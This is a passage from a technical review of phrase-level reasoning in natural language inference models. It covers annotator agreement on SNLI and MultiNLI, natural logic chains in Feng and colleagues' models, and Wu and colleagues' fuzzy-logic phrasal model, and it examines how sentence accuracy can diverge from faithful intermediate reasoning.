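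Oddly, the test is better at detecting the subtler variant. For the hypothesis "Several men are asleep," that variant labels "several men" as contradiction and "are asleep" as entailment. If a person highlighted "asleep," the entailment label counts as an error.

The table compares correct phrase labels with plain label copying for the original fishing-net pair, assuming that a person highlighted "one man" in the hypothesis. The scores are calculated from the published definitions.

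| Measure | Correct phrase labels | Label copying |
|---|---|---|
| F-score for contradiction | 1.00 | 0.51 |
| F-score for entailment | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| IOU with the highlighted words | 1.00 | 0.40 |
| Span accuracy | 100% | 100% |

Penalizing a model for giving the decisive label to spans that nobody highlighted wouldn't really fix the scoring on e-SNLI, because some of those spans may deserve the label. In another example from Stacey and colleagues, the premise describes two women embracing while holding to-go packages. The hypothesis calls them sisters, says they are hugging goodbye and adds that they have just eaten lunch. All three details are neutral, and the researchers' model finds all three. A worker had to mention only one, so the penalty could lower the model's score for correct labels.

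The best evidence against copying in this model is its design. It judges each span using the whole premise but not the rest of the hypothesis, so when it judges "a man" it can't tell that the surfboard makes the pair neutral. It also has separate detectors for neutral and contradictory spans. Training pushes the outputs of both toward zero on every span of an entailment pair, which discourages the model from calling "a man" neutral everywhere.

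This protection weakens for long spans. The model also judges combinations of neighboring spans, which can reveal most of the hypothesis. Stacey and colleagues noticed that the model tended to rely on these longer spans. Hiding them in 10% of the training examples raised span accuracy without a matching gain in sentence accuracy.

### How reliable is the human standard?

Wu and colleagues measured human agreement by treating one annotator's analysis as correct, scoring another's against it, and averaging over all pairs of annotators. They did the same with MultiNLI.

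| Category | Human F-score, SNLI | Human F-score, MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|
| Entailment | 84.71 | 85.15 |
| Contradiction | 71.01 | 73.44 |
| Neutral | 55.12 | not scored |
| Unaligned, premise | 82.46 | 73.18 |
| Unaligned, hypothesis | 61.80 | 46.31 |

The figure for entailment is high partly because annotators knew the sentence label, and an entailment label determines the label of every matched phrase. They could then disagree only about which phrases to match and where each phrase ends. When the sentence label was contradiction, they could also disagree about the phrase labels.

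Neutral phrases are the hardest, as one of the group's examples shows. The premise describes an elderly couple looking at black and white photos, and the hypothesis describes octogenarians "in heavy coats" admiring "the old photographs." Wu and colleagues label the two photo phrases as neutral and the coats as unaligned. Another careful reader might decide that black and white photos are old and label the photo phrases as entailment. The coats make the sentence pair neutral in either case, so the sentence label can't be used to decide which phrase label is right.

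On MultiNLI, agreement about neutral phrases was so low that Wu and colleagues dropped the category, leaving 60 of the 100 pairs. They attribute the low agreement to the data, in which the two sentences of a neutral pair often have few related phrases. Without neutral pairs, the MultiNLI scores don't measure how well a model reasons when the answer is neutral.

The choice of annotators also matters. Wu and colleagues decided against crowd workers because newcomers agreed so poorly. Training makes annotators more consistent, but some of what they learn is convention, such as when to leave a phrase unaligned. Three people from one lab may share conventions that equally competent annotators elsewhere would not follow.

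The sample is also small. Wu and colleagues argue that 100 pairs are enough and report an extremely small p-value for their model's advantage over the baselines. But that calculation uses the variation between five training runs, all scored on the same 100 pairs, so it doesn't measure how much the scores would change with a different 100.

A model can score above the level of human agreement without being any better than a human, because Wu and colleagues score each model against all three annotators and average the results. On neutral phrases, a model that reproduced one annotator's analysis exactly would get 100 against that person and about 55 against each of the others. Its average would be about 70 (calculated from the published agreement), which is 15 points above the human figure.

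Reported agreement about highlights is higher, but the numbers are not comparable. DeYoung and colleagues report an F-score of 0.80 for e-SNLI, comparing each of three annotators with the majority. Each annotator's choices help determine that majority, which raises the score.

### A larger set of annotated phrase pairs

*Explaining Interactions Between Text Spans* (Ray Choudhury, Atanasova and Augenstein, 2023) introduced SpanEx, a dataset that records how people connect specific parts of two texts. It covers 3,865 SNLI pairs and 3,206 pairs from a fact-checking dataset. Three professional annotators worked on each pair, after training on 200 examples from each source.

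The annotators marked whether two spans mean the same thing, are opposites, or differ in that one is more general. Like Wu and colleagues' annotators, they saw the correct sentence label, and strict rules tied their choices to it. For example, they could mark spans as opposites only in contradictions, and had to mark at least one such pair in each contradiction. The organizers sent back any annotation that broke the rules.

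These relations translate fairly easily into phrase labels. Opposites correspond to contradiction, and a hypothesis span with the same or a more general meaning corresponds to entailment. SpanEx's contradictory pairs also contain spans that match in meaning, so the dataset could expose label copying on far more sentences than Wu and colleagues' 100. However, it automatically treats any span an annotator left unmarked as having no counterpart, so oversights can't be distinguished from deliberate decisions.

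Annotators marked both the largest meaningful spans, such as "two women" and "two men," and the smallest, such as "women" and "men." The table shows how many of the three marked the same connection in SNLI. A loose match requires only one shared word on each side. (The percentages are calculated from the published counts.)

| Spans and type of match | One annotator | Two annotators | All three |
|---|---|---|---|
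| Large spans, exact match | 52% | 23% | 24% |
| Large spans, loose match | 11% | 24% | 65% |
| Small spans, exact match | 54% | 34% | 11% |
| Small spans, loose match | 45% | 36% | 20% |

Annotators disagree about large spans mostly over where a phrase begins and ends, and loose matching reduces this disagreement. Most of the disagreement about small spans remains even with loose matching. Ray Choudhury and colleagues conclude that annotators often gave complementary reasons for the same label.

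When all three annotators marked exactly the same connection, they largely agreed on its type, with a kappa of about 0.85 (kappa measures agreement beyond chance, where 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect). The rules make agreement easier, because the sentence label already excludes some types. Still, people seem to disagree more about which phrases to compare than about how two phrases are related.

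### When people agree on the label but not on the reason

*LiTEx* (2025) shows that such differences are common. It sorts written explanations into eight kinds of reasoning, such as a difference in word meaning, missing information or world knowledge. Of 1,002 e-SNLI items with three explanations each, 61.2% had explanations of more than one kind, although all three people were explaining the same label.

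Two people can highlight the same words for different reasons. In one example, both highlighted "sweatshirt" and "tank top," but one reasoned that people don't usually wear the two together, and the other that nobody wears a tank top in Alaska. A score based on highlight overlap would count their reasons as identical.

All explanations were of one kind for 52% of neutral items but only 22% of entailment items. Wu and colleagues found the opposite pattern for phrases, with the highest agreement on entailment and the lowest on neutral. The samples and measures differ, but the contrast makes sense. People who read a neutral pair often give the same kind of reason, that the premise doesn't mention something, without agreeing on how to divide and match the phrases. For entailment, the sentence label forces the phrase labels to agree even when people have different reasons in mind.

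*In the Eye of the Beholder* (2026) points out that e-SNLI's workers were explaining labels that other people had chosen. This complicates using e-SNLI to score phrase-level reasoning. LiveNLI and VariErr, two smaller datasets based on MultiNLI, avoid the problem by asking the same person for a label and a reason.

In *Agree, Disagree, Explain*, Hong, Chen and colleagues (2025) applied the eight categories to both VariErr and LiveNLI. Even when four annotators all chose the same label, two of their explanations fell into the same category only 76% of the time in VariErr and 62% in LiveNLI. Annotators who gave the same kind of reason were likely to choose the same label, but choosing the same label was a weaker sign that they had the same kind of reason.

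In one item, the premise describes an author who starts with hunches about what can go wrong in managing an agency and what evidence would support or contradict them. The hypothesis is that the hunches weren't realistic. One annotator chose contradiction because the author gave supporting evidence. Another chose contradiction because the premise never calls the hunches unrealistic, and several others gave nearly the same reason for choosing neutral. A phrase-based analysis would have to decide whether "weren't realistic" conflicts with something in the premise or has no counterpart there, and the annotators disagreed about this.

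Individual habits account for some of this. Hong and colleagues found that one LiveNLI annotator relied on everyday inferences about the world in 54% of explanations, and another in 16%. *Human Label Variation as Stable Signal* (2026) finds that VariErr annotators differ in how often they use each label, and concludes that ambiguous sentences alone don't explain their disagreements. With only three annotators, such habits can noticeably influence the standard researchers use to score a model.

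A low phrase score can therefore mean that a model reasoned badly or that it chose another acceptable analysis. In the fishing-net example, a model might match the longer phrase "several men helping each other" with "one man" and label the pair as a contradiction. This is reasonable, since one man can't help "each other." But against the original analysis, its contradiction score falls from 1 to 0.77, and its score for unaligned premise phrases falls to zero. Label copying gets 0.51 for contradiction on the same example, so the alternative analysis still scores higher on that measure, though by less than one might expect.

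Scoring a model against whichever annotator it matches best would remove the penalty for choosing one acceptable analysis over another. DeYoung and colleagues similarly count a phrase as correct if it matches any of the human rationales. This works only if an annotator wrote down the analysis the model chose, and three annotators may miss several good ones.

Another option is to ask people whether a given analysis is acceptable. VariErr did this for written explanations, collecting 7,732 judgments on 1,933 explanations to separate mistakes from legitimate differences of opinion. Judges could assess phrase labels the same way, and would probably accept the longer phrase about the men but reject the claim that pulling in a fishing net contradicts holding it. The drawback is that every new model would need a new round of judging, whereas researchers can reuse a fixed set of annotated pairs.

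## Do models that chain logical relations reach the label by valid steps?

Natural logic is stricter than the induction rule. It has seven relations instead of three phrase labels, and their order affects the result. Feng and colleagues' two natural logic models, from 2020 and 2022, learn these relations mainly from sentence labels. Both models often reached a label by invalid steps. The 2022 experiments include versions with nearly the same sentence accuracy but clearly different reasoning.

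### Relations, projection and composition

Both models use a form of natural logic that Bill MacCartney and Christopher Manning published in 2009. It treats the meaning of a phrase as a set, so "cat" stands for the set of all cats. The relation between two phrases is the relation between their sets. The last column of the table shows the NLI label when the relation holds between two whole sentences.

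| Relation | Meaning | Example | Sentence label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equivalence | the sets are the same | mom, mother | entailment |
| Forward entailment | the first set is part of the second | cat, animal | entailment |
| Reverse entailment | the second set is part of the first | animal, cat | neutral |
| Negation | no overlap, and together they include everything | human, nonhuman | contradiction |
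| Alternation | no overlap, but some things are in neither | cat, dog | contradiction |
| Cover | some overlap, and together they include everything | animal, nonhuman | neutral |
| Independence | any other case | happy, student | neutral |

A system first finds the relation between each pair of matching phrases. It then adjusts these relations for words such as "not" and "all," an operation called projection. "Not" swaps forward and reverse entailment. For example, every cat is an animal, so anything that is not an animal is not a cat. "All" does the same, but only to the noun that follows it, so "all cats are running" still entails "all cats are moving."

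Feng and colleagues illustrate projection with a premise about a child who "does not love" sports and a hypothesis about a kid who "doesn't like" table tennis. "Sports" is broader than "table tennis," so the relation is reverse entailment, and "not" turns it into forward entailment. They treat the other two pairs of phrases as equivalent and conclude that the premise entails the hypothesis. One of these equivalences is doubtful, because a child who doesn't love sports may still like them. Strictly speaking, the relation between "does not love" and "doesn't like" is reverse entailment, which would make the sentence pair neutral.

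The last operation, composition, combines the projected relations from left to right using a fixed table. If a poodle is a dog and no dog is a cat, then no poodle is a cat, so forward entailment followed by alternation gives alternation. In the reverse order, alternation followed by forward entailment gives independence, because knowing that no cat is a dog and every dog is an animal doesn't determine how cats relate to animals.

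### Two chains with the same result

The previous section's example pairs a premise that mentions a fountain with the hypothesis that a biker rides next to the ocean. The 2022 model starts from equivalence and processes the hypothesis as three phrases. The table shows the model's chain next to an invalid one that leads to the same label.

| Hypothesis phrase | Model's relation | Result so far | Invalid relation | Result so far |
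|---|---|---|---|---|
| A biker rides | forward entailment | forward entailment | alternation | alternation |
| next to | equivalence | forward entailment | equivalence | alternation |
| the ocean | alternation | alternation | equivalence | alternation |

Both chains end in alternation, so both give the label contradiction. But the steps in the invalid chain imply that the premise rules out a biker riding and that a fountain is the same thing as the ocean.

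The model's own chain also depends on SNLI's assumption that both sentences describe the same scene, because they could otherwise be about different bikers. The projection rules for "some" account for this by turning alternation into independence, which would make the pair neutral.

The 2022 model merges negation with alternation and leaves out cover, which is rare in NLI data. Three phrases, each with one of the five remaining relations, can form 125 chains. If no word in the sentence changes the relations, 12 of these chains end in contradiction, 8 in entailment and 105 in neutral (calculated from the published composition table). In 8 of the 12 contradiction chains, the alternation is on a phrase other than "the ocean."

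For comparison, 19 of the 27 possible sets of three phrase labels give contradiction under the induction rule. A correct contradiction label is therefore more informative under natural logic than under the induction rule. A correct neutral label still reveals very little, because once a chain reaches independence, no later step can change the result.

### The 2020 model and its training objective

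The 2020 model assigns relations to individual words. For each hypothesis word, it computes a weighted mixture of the premise words that match it best and estimates how likely each relation is. A grammar parser supplies the projections. As the model moves through the hypothesis, it keeps a probability for each possible state, which is the result so far.

Feng and colleagues trained this model to maximize the total probability of all chains that lead to the correct label:

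p(label | sentences) = Σ p(label | chain) × p(chain | sentences)

The sum covers every possible chain, valid or not. Suppose a model gives the valid biker chain a probability of 0.6 and the 11 other contradiction chains a combined probability of 0.1, for a total of 0.7. A second model with 0.1 for the valid chain and 0.6 for the others has the same total, so training does not favor the first model.

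In practice, the model scores each label by its most likely final relation. For entailment, it uses the more probable of equivalence and forward entailment. But each final relation's probability is a sum over all the chains that lead to it, so invalid chains still count. When Feng and colleagues introduced the 2022 model, they named this as a weakness of the earlier one, which had to rely on strong constraints to find meaningful relations.

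### Testing the intermediate states

To test the steps themselves, the group needed sentences for which the correct state after each word was known. They began with about 1,100 sentence pairs from an existing test set, where the two sentences in each pair differ by an added or dropped word or phrase. Annotators then replaced a noun in one of the two sentences, which produced 5,858 pairs with two differences each. The researchers computed the correct states and labels using the rules of natural logic. A manual check of 300 pairs found errors in about 3%.

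In one pair, the premise is "Some delegates finished the survey on time" and the hypothesis is "Some individuals finished the survey." Delegates are individuals, so the state changes from equivalence to forward entailment at "individuals." Dropping "on time" is another forward entailment, which leaves the state unchanged.

The group scored only the points where the state changes. Precision is the share of the model's changes that were correct, and recall is the share of the correct changes that the model found. In this example, a model could therefore get a perfect score without detecting that "on time" is missing.

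| Version of the 2020 model | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Full model | 0.54 | 0.49 |
| Without the memory component | 0.49 | 0.46 |
| Without the memory component or the constraints on word relations | 0.12 | 0.15 |

The memory component is a network that uses earlier words to help combine the relations. Removing it made little difference, and most of the drop came from also removing the constraints. One constraint treats identical matched words as equivalent. Because the two sentences in each test pair are mostly identical, this rule alone gives the correct relation for most words. Its share of the effect is unknown because the constraints were all removed at once, but sentence labels alone taught the model little about the correct steps.

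Even the full model got only about half of its state changes right. It gave the correct final label for 60% of the pairs, but Feng and colleagues did not report how many of those labels came from correct chains. They also did not report sentence-level accuracy for the two reduced versions, so this experiment can't show whether their final labels got worse along with their steps.

### Revising chains during training

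The 2022 model works with phrases instead of words, which greatly reduces the number of possible chains. It also uses GPT-2, a language model that reads text from left to right and was pretrained on a large amount of text.

Feng and colleagues replaced the sum over all chains with reinforcement learning. During training, the model samples one relation for each phrase and composes them. If the resulting label is correct, every relation in the chain receives a reward of 1. If the label is wrong, the penalties for a three-phrase chain are normally 0.25, 0.5 and 1, with the largest for the last phrase.

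This alone doesn't solve the problem, because the invalid biker chain would earn the same reward as the valid one. The rewards even favor an invalid chain when the two sentences in an entailment pair mean exactly the same thing. Such pairs are rare in SNLI, so the model gets no positive reward for ending in equivalence and can earn the reward only by making a mistake.

The group therefore added a procedure called introspective revision, which has three steps:

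1. An alignment tool matches each hypothesis phrase with a premise phrase. Simple rules and WordNet, a database of word meanings, then suggest possible relations between them.
2. The procedure tries up to three of these suggestions, starting with the one the model considers most likely. It usually accepts a change that gives the correct label, and it can also accept one that doesn't if the model finds the suggested relation likely enough.
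3. If the label is still wrong, the procedure looks for a single change that would correct it, giving preference to WordNet's suggestions.

The model then learns equally from the original chain and the revised one. Revision happens only during training, because it requires the correct label.

The rules are rough because they treat a longer phrase as entailing any shorter phrase it contains, which is right for "white cat" and "cat" but wrong for "fake gun" and "gun." WordNet also provides very little information about contradictions. For example, it lists "hot" and "cold" as opposites, but not "fountain" and "ocean." The procedure found an average of 2.4 suggestions per sentence pair, but only 0.012 per pair were alternations, or about one for every 80 pairs.

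Another addition helps the model learn reverse entailment. SNLI's neutral label doesn't distinguish this relation from independence, so the group swapped the premise and hypothesis of entailment pairs. They rewarded the model on these pairs only if its final state was reverse entailment. This gives the model information that the original sentence labels don't contain.

### The same accuracy with different reasoning

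Feng and colleagues removed parts of the 2022 model one at a time and measured how each removal affected SNLI accuracy, the graduate students' ratings of 100 rationales, and the accuracy of the intermediate states in the two-difference pairs.

| Model | SNLI accuracy | Rationales judged plausible | Intermediate-state accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full 2022 model | 87.5% | 80 of 100 | 0.52 |
| Without swapped pairs | 87.8% | 75 of 100 | 0.51 |
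| Without WordNet suggestions | 87.6% | 67 of 100 | 0.44 |
| Without any revision | 87.6% | 68 of 100 | 0.43 |
| 2020 model | 81.2% | 52 of 100 | 0.44 |

Removing revision changed SNLI accuracy by only 0.1 percentage points, but the number of plausible rationales fell from 80 to 68 and intermediate-state accuracy fell from 0.52 to 0.43. The full model had the best reasoning scores of the four 2022 versions and the lowest sentence accuracy. The accuracy differences are too small to show that revision hurts, but a developer choosing by accuracy would have had no reason to keep it.

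The version without WordNet suggestions still revised its chains, but only to correct the label. Its reasoning scores were almost identical to those of the version without any revision. The improvement in reasoning therefore came from WordNet's information about the phrases rather than from revising chains to correct the label.

Comparing the version without revision to the 2020 model supports the same conclusion. The version without revision scored 6.4 points higher than the 2020 model on SNLI accuracy, but its intermediate states were no better. Its number of plausible rationales did rise, from 52 to 68. However, a rationale only has to contain the right phrases, while a state also has to name the right relation.

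The human judgments come from a small sample. If the two sets of ratings were independent, a difference as large as 80 versus 68 would occur by chance about one time in twenty (calculated from the published totals). The intermediate-state result is more reliable because that dataset has thousands of pairs. But removing revision also lowered final-label accuracy on those pairs, from 62.2% to 53.3%. The problem therefore showed up partly in sentence accuracy on this harder dataset, though not on ordinary SNLI pairs.

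None of the versions reasoned very reliably. Even the best one got only about half of the intermediate states right, although these pairs are deliberately different from the SNLI pairs it was trained on. The model mislabels about one SNLI pair in eight, so some of the 20 rejected rationales probably belong to pairs it mislabeled.

### How the encoder can give away the answer

Feng and colleagues also tested a version of the 2022 model that used BERT instead of GPT-2 as its encoder, the part that turns words into lists of numbers for the later steps. The evaluators judged only 29 of its 100 rationales plausible, and its intermediate-state accuracy was 0.28. In 82% of the judged cases, the model reached its final answer at the first phrase and then chose relations that left it unchanged.

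The two encoders differ in which words they can use. Both rely on attention, which updates the numbers for each word using information from other words. GPT-2's attention runs in one direction, so a word receives information only from the words before it. BERT's runs in both directions. When the model assigns a relation to "a biker rides," the two encoders therefore provide different information:

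- With GPT-2, the model has the whole premise and the words "a biker rides." It has no information yet about the ocean.
- With BERT, the numbers for "a biker rides" can already include information about the ocean and its conflict with the fountain.

So the BERT version can predict the label for the whole pair before it chooses any relation, and a reward that depends on the final label doesn't discourage this. When this happens, the model displays the invalid chain from the biker example.

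One-directional attention has a weakness at the end of the sentence. By the last phrase, GPT-2 has information about the whole hypothesis, so the model could choose equivalence for every earlier phrase and determine the label at the last one. Feng and colleagues argue that training discourages this because the model has no information about which phrase is last. If it puts off the decision and no phrase follows, it gets the label wrong and is penalized.

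This argument is reasonable but not conclusive, because grammar often indicates where a sentence ends. "A biker rides next to" needs another phrase, while "A biker rides next to the ocean" could be complete. The rationale test wouldn't detect the delay in this example either, because the phrase that justifies the label comes last.

The group also tried hiding both earlier and later hypothesis phrases from the model as it judged each one. This guards more strongly against late decisions, but SNLI accuracy fell to 75.9%. They attribute the drop partly to changing how GPT-2 normally processes text, which makes what it had already learned less useful. They didn't report rationale scores for this version, so it is unclear whether its reasoning improved.

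There appears to be no published SNLI accuracy for the version with BERT. Feng and colleagues left it out of their accuracy comparison and noted only that it gave the same final labels as the main model in the examples they displayed. The abstract of Feng's thesis, *Neuro-Symbolic Methods for Natural Language Inference and Question Answering*, which covers both models, gives no figure either. An ordinary BERT classifier scored 90.1% in the group's experiments, and deciding at the first phrase could in principle preserve that accuracy. Without the actual figure, this version can't serve as an example of high sentence accuracy with poor reasoning. The comparison with and without revision is better evidence that the two can occur together.

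The version with BERT weakens the group's claim that the 2022 model's explanations are faithful because its label follows from the displayed chain. The label also follows from the chain in the version with BERT, but those chains mostly record a decision made at the first phrase.

### Checking each step separately

A newer approach checks each step instead of relying on the final label to correct the steps. In *Prove What You Can* (2026), a language model writes a short proof in ordinary language. The system then translates each step into formal logic and tests whether the step's conclusion follows from its supporting statements. An invalid step can fail this test even if the final answer is correct.

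The result depends on the translation and on the system's background knowledge. Most people would accept the step from "the child doesn't like sports" to "the child doesn't love sports," but a formal system that treats "like" and "love" as unrelated words would reject it. Much of the reasoning about photo captions depends on such everyday knowledge, so a strict checker could reject many steps that people consider sound.

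## Does higher sentence accuracy go with better phrase-level reasoning?

Feng and colleagues mostly removed parts from a single model in their experiments, while Wu and colleagues compared different kinds of model. Wu and colleagues measured each model's sentence accuracy on SNLI and its agreement with human phrase labels on the 100 pairs they had annotated. The version with the best phrase labels had the lowest sentence accuracy. But that version labeled phrases much better in the sentence pairs it classified correctly than in those it got wrong, so the two measures are not simply opposed.

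### How the phrasal model works

The model of Wu and colleagues takes four steps:

1. It splits both sentences into phrases with simple grammatical rules, taking prepositional phrases first, then noun phrases, verb phrases and any remaining content words. "The woman is showing off her blue dog at the playground" becomes "at the playground," "the woman," "her blue dog" and "is showing off." Empty words such as "there is" drop out.
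2. It matches phrases across the two sentences. Sentence-BERT, a network that gives similar texts similar lists of numbers, provides local features from the phrase alone and global features from the whole sentence. The similarity of two phrases is 0.6 times their global similarity plus 0.4 times their local similarity. They form a pair only if each is the other's closest match. The model pairs every leftover phrase with an empty placeholder.
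3. A small neural network estimates the probabilities of entailment (E), contradiction (C) and neutral (N) for each pair.
4. The three fuzzy-logic formulas described earlier combine these probabilities into a sentence label. The entailment score S(E) is a geometric mean, the contradiction score S(C) is a maximum, and the neutral score S(N) is a maximum multiplied by 1 − S(C).

The network in the third step can use local features, global features or both. With only local features, it labels each pair without information about the rest of the sentence, although the matching in the second step still uses the whole sentence.

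### Why training can favor a wrong phrase label

The fishing-net example showed that a wrong phrase label can raise the probability of the correct sentence label. A simpler case shows how much this depends on sentence length and the network's certainty. Suppose a sentence pair with the gold label contradiction has two aligned phrase pairs. The first is an entailment, with probabilities (0.9, 0.05, 0.05) for E, C and N, and the second is a contradiction, with (0.1, 0.8, 0.1). The table shows what happens if the network wrongly gives the first pair the same probabilities as the second.

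| First phrase pair | S(E) | S(C) | S(N) | Probability of contradiction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labeled correctly | 0.30 | 0.80 | 0.02 | 0.71 |
| Labeled wrongly | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.02 | 0.87 |

Training minimizes the negative logarithm of the gold label's probability, which is 0.34 for the correct phrase labels and 0.14 for the wrong ones.

Longer sentences make this worse. With three correctly labeled entailments and one contradiction, the single low value has less effect on the geometric mean, and the probability of contradiction falls to 0.60. Labeling all four pairs as contradictions still gives 0.87.

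The preference fades as the network becomes more certain, but slowly. If the probabilities in the two-pair example are 0.98 for the chosen label and 0.01 for each of the others, correct labels give 0.91 and wrong ones 0.99. At 0.998 and 0.001, the figures are 0.97 and 0.999. (All of these are calculations from the published formulas.)

Traditional fuzzy logic multiplies the probabilities without taking a root, which would narrow the gap in the original example to 0.88 versus 0.96. Wu and colleagues rejected the plain product because it made entailment scores so small that the model was hard to train.

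Other sentences that contain the same phrases can penalize such errors, as with label copying in general, but much less when the network uses global features.

### Accuracy and phrase scores across models

Wu and colleagues compared their phrasal model with Feng and colleagues' 2020 word-level natural logic model and with the model trained to copy sentence labels, which uses the same phrases and matches as the phrasal model. The mean F-score is the ordinary average of the five category scores.

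| Model | Sentence accuracy | Mean F-score |
|---|---|---|
| Word-level natural logic | 79.91% | 29.59 |
| Trained to copy sentence labels | 85.76% | 52.52 |
| Phrasal model, local features | 79.36% | 59.93 |
| Phrasal model, combined features | 87.56% | 56.32 |
| Human annotators | not measured | 71.02 |

The local version ranks last in accuracy, about half a point below the natural logic model and 6.4 points below the copying model. But its F-score is twice the natural logic model's and 7.4 points higher than the copying model's.

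Sentence accuracy and phrase-level reasoning can also improve together, however. The combined version beats the copying model on both measures. Training Sentence-BERT with the rest of the model, instead of leaving it unchanged, raised accuracy by 3 points in both the local and combined versions and slightly raised their F-scores.

The scores for individual labels show where the local and combined versions differ. In his thesis on the same project, *Neural Fuzzy Logic Reasoning for Natural Language Inference*, Wu (2022) also calculated a floor for each label, which is the score for giving that label to every word.

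| Model | Entailment | Contradiction | Neutral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same label for every word | 63.07 | 18.55 | 21.41 |
| Word-level natural logic | 62.72 | 17.49 | 1.50 |
| Trained to copy sentence labels | 62.40 | 34.76 | 37.04 |
| Phrasal model, combined features | 69.91 | 39.97 | 43.31 |
| Phrasal model, local features | 82.44 | 44.10 | 44.69 |
| Human annotators | 84.71 | 71.01 | 55.12 |

Most of the loss from adding global features is in entailment, where the score falls by 12.5 points. This would happen if the model sometimes copied a contradiction or neutral label onto phrases that match. The natural logic model scores below the floor on all three labels, and the copying model scores below it on entailment, although both get at least 79% of the sentence labels right.

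The local version is almost as good as a human on entailment but far behind on contradiction, so its mean F-score of 59.93 is mediocre, even though it is the best in the group. In typical SNLI pairs, most matched phrases agree, so a model can score well on entailment without being good at finding the phrase that causes a conflict.

### Breaking the reasoning without losing accuracy

If the displayed steps produce the label, damaging them should lower accuracy. Wu and colleagues tested this by replacing one component at a time and retraining the model, leaving Sentence-BERT unchanged.

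| Version | Accuracy, combined | Mean F, combined | Accuracy, local | Mean F, local |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 84.53% | 56.04 | 76.33% | 58.98 |
| Averaging instead of the logical rule | 84.96% | 49.77 | 79.61% | 55.81 |
| Phrases based on the verb and its roles | 83.11% | 47.01 | 71.10% | 49.09 |
| Random phrase boundaries | 83.09% | 44.87 | 72.44% | 43.99 |
| Random matching of phrases | 82.49% | 38.18 | 68.52% | 35.05 |

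Random matching is the clearest case. The model might compare "a kid in red" with "watching TV" and "in a garden" with "a child," so its phrase labels can't explain much. With combined features, it still gets 82.49% of sentence labels right, only 2 points less than with sensible matches. With local features, random matching lowers accuracy by nearly 8 points, so the local version depends much more on having the right phrases to compare.

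Even so, 68.52% is about twice the score from always choosing the most common label. Some random matches are correct, and a single hypothesis phrase may be a clue to the label. Local features therefore reduce the opportunities for shortcuts but don't eliminate them.

Averaging, by contrast, rewards label copying directly. This version computes all three sentence scores as geometric means of the phrase probabilities, so one contradictory phrase is no longer enough to make the sentence label a contradiction. In the worked example, the correct phrase labels would now give the wrong sentence label, with scores of 0.30 for entailment, 0.20 for contradiction and 0.07 for neutral. If the first pair is mislabeled as a contradiction, the contradiction score rises to 0.80 and the sentence label becomes correct.

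With combined features, this change raised accuracy by 0.43 points and lowered the mean F-score by 6.3. The accuracy gain comes from a single run and is only about twice the usual variation between runs, so it may be luck, but accuracy didn't fall. The mean F-score understates the drop in phrase quality because it includes the two unaligned categories, whose scores didn't change. Over the three phrase labels alone, the average falls from 50.6 to 40.2 (calculated from the published scores), slightly lower than with random matching.

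Wu and colleagues conclude that global features let the model "bypass meaningful reasoning." With these features, the network can predict the label of the whole sentence pair from any phrase pair, and averaging then combines several such predictions. This explanation fits the pattern in the table, including the small effect of random matching. Phrase scores fell in the full model, whereas they should have risen if global features mainly helped the model interpret phrases in context, as people do.

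Averaging also raised accuracy by more than 3 points in the local version, where the network can't infer the sentence label and so can't copy it. A likely reason is that averaging combines weak evidence from many phrases, whereas under the logical rule one confident mistake can determine the label. Bypassing is therefore probably not the only reason accuracy and phrase quality diverge.

### A design rule that is not enough

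*Weakly Supervised Reasoning by Neuro-Symbolic Approaches* (Liu, Lu and Mou, 2023) describes the general approach behind the phrasal model, which Mou also helped develop. One of its principles is that every connection from input to output should pass through the symbolic steps. The phrasal model follows this principle, since it computes the sentence label only from phrase probabilities. But with global features, those probabilities can still carry information about the whole sentence.

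The same chapter gives an example from another task, answering questions about tables. A system had to choose a sequence of operations, such as selecting a row and then finding the largest value in a column, but its training used only the final answers. It answered 75.8% of questions correctly but found the entire correct sequence for only 49.5%. On the two harder types of question, it got about 52% of the answers right but none of the sequences. It had learned only the last step or two. Liu and colleagues explain that a wrong early step still left about an even chance of the right answer.

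They then pretrained the system's choice of columns using a neural network that had learned the task separately. The share of correct answers rose to 99.8% and of correct sequences to 97.6%. Accuracy and reasoning improved together here because wrong steps had caused many wrong answers. On SNLI, wrong phrase labels cause very few wrong sentence labels in the combined version of the phrasal model, so better reasoning can raise its accuracy only slightly.

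### Why phrase scores are higher when the label is right

Wu and colleagues also divided the annotated pairs according to whether the model had classified them correctly.

| | Local features | Combined features |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence labels correct | 75.4% | 87.8% |
| Mean F-score when the label is correct | 65.71 | 58.68 |
| Mean F-score when the label is wrong | 40.74 | 37.58 |
| Mean F-score overall | 59.93 | 56.32 |

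In both versions, phrase scores are more than 20 points higher when the sentence label is correct. Wu and colleagues take this as a sign that their rules make sense, and it is also evidence that sentence accuracy has some value. Within one model's answers, a user has more reason to trust the phrase labels behind a correct answer than those behind a wrong one.

Part of this relationship is built in, because the annotators knew the gold label and chose phrase labels to explain it. If their analysis follows the induction rule and the model applies the rule strictly, a wrong sentence label means there is at least one disagreement about the phrases, though a correct label does not ensure any agreement. Difficult sentences probably also cause errors at both levels.

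The reversal between models is compatible with this. Comparing easier and harder sentence pairs within a model keeps its way of reaching answers the same, whereas that changes from one model to another. The combined version has more pairs in the better group, but its phrase scores are lower in both groups.

A rough calculation separates the two effects. Weighting the local version's two scores by its accuracy gives 59.6. With the combined version's higher accuracy and the same two scores, the result would be 62.7. Replacing these with the combined version's own scores brings it down to 56.1. Higher accuracy alone would have added about 3 points, and poorer phrase labels took away more than 6. (The results differ slightly from the published totals because an F-score over all pairs is not an exact weighted average.)

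The comparison in the wrong-label group is shaky because it uses about 25 pairs for the local version and 12 for the combined one. Some of the model's labels may also be counted as wrong because the gold label is mistaken. In an example from Wu's thesis, the premise describes people shopping for vegetables at an outdoor market, and the hypothesis says they are shopping for "veggies and fruit." The gold label is entailment. The model finds no counterpart for "fruit" and predicts neutral, which is the better answer but counts as an error in sentence accuracy.

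### How well the comparison holds up

The published comparison makes the natural logic model look worse than it is. Its geometric mean is 0 only because it cannot leave hypothesis words unaligned. Without the category for unaligned hypothesis words, the model scores about 18, compared with 55 for the combined version of the phrasal model.

Even the 18 is largely due to the neutral score of 1.50, which may partly reflect a difference in format. If a hypothesis adds "in heavy coats," the natural logic model has to match "coats" with some premise word. It might sensibly find the two unrelated, which Wu and colleagues translate as neutral, but the annotators marked the phrase as unaligned. Leaving out neutral as well gives about 42 against 60, calculated from the published scores. The natural logic model still comes last, and the difference in format doesn't explain why its contradiction score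 is below the floor.

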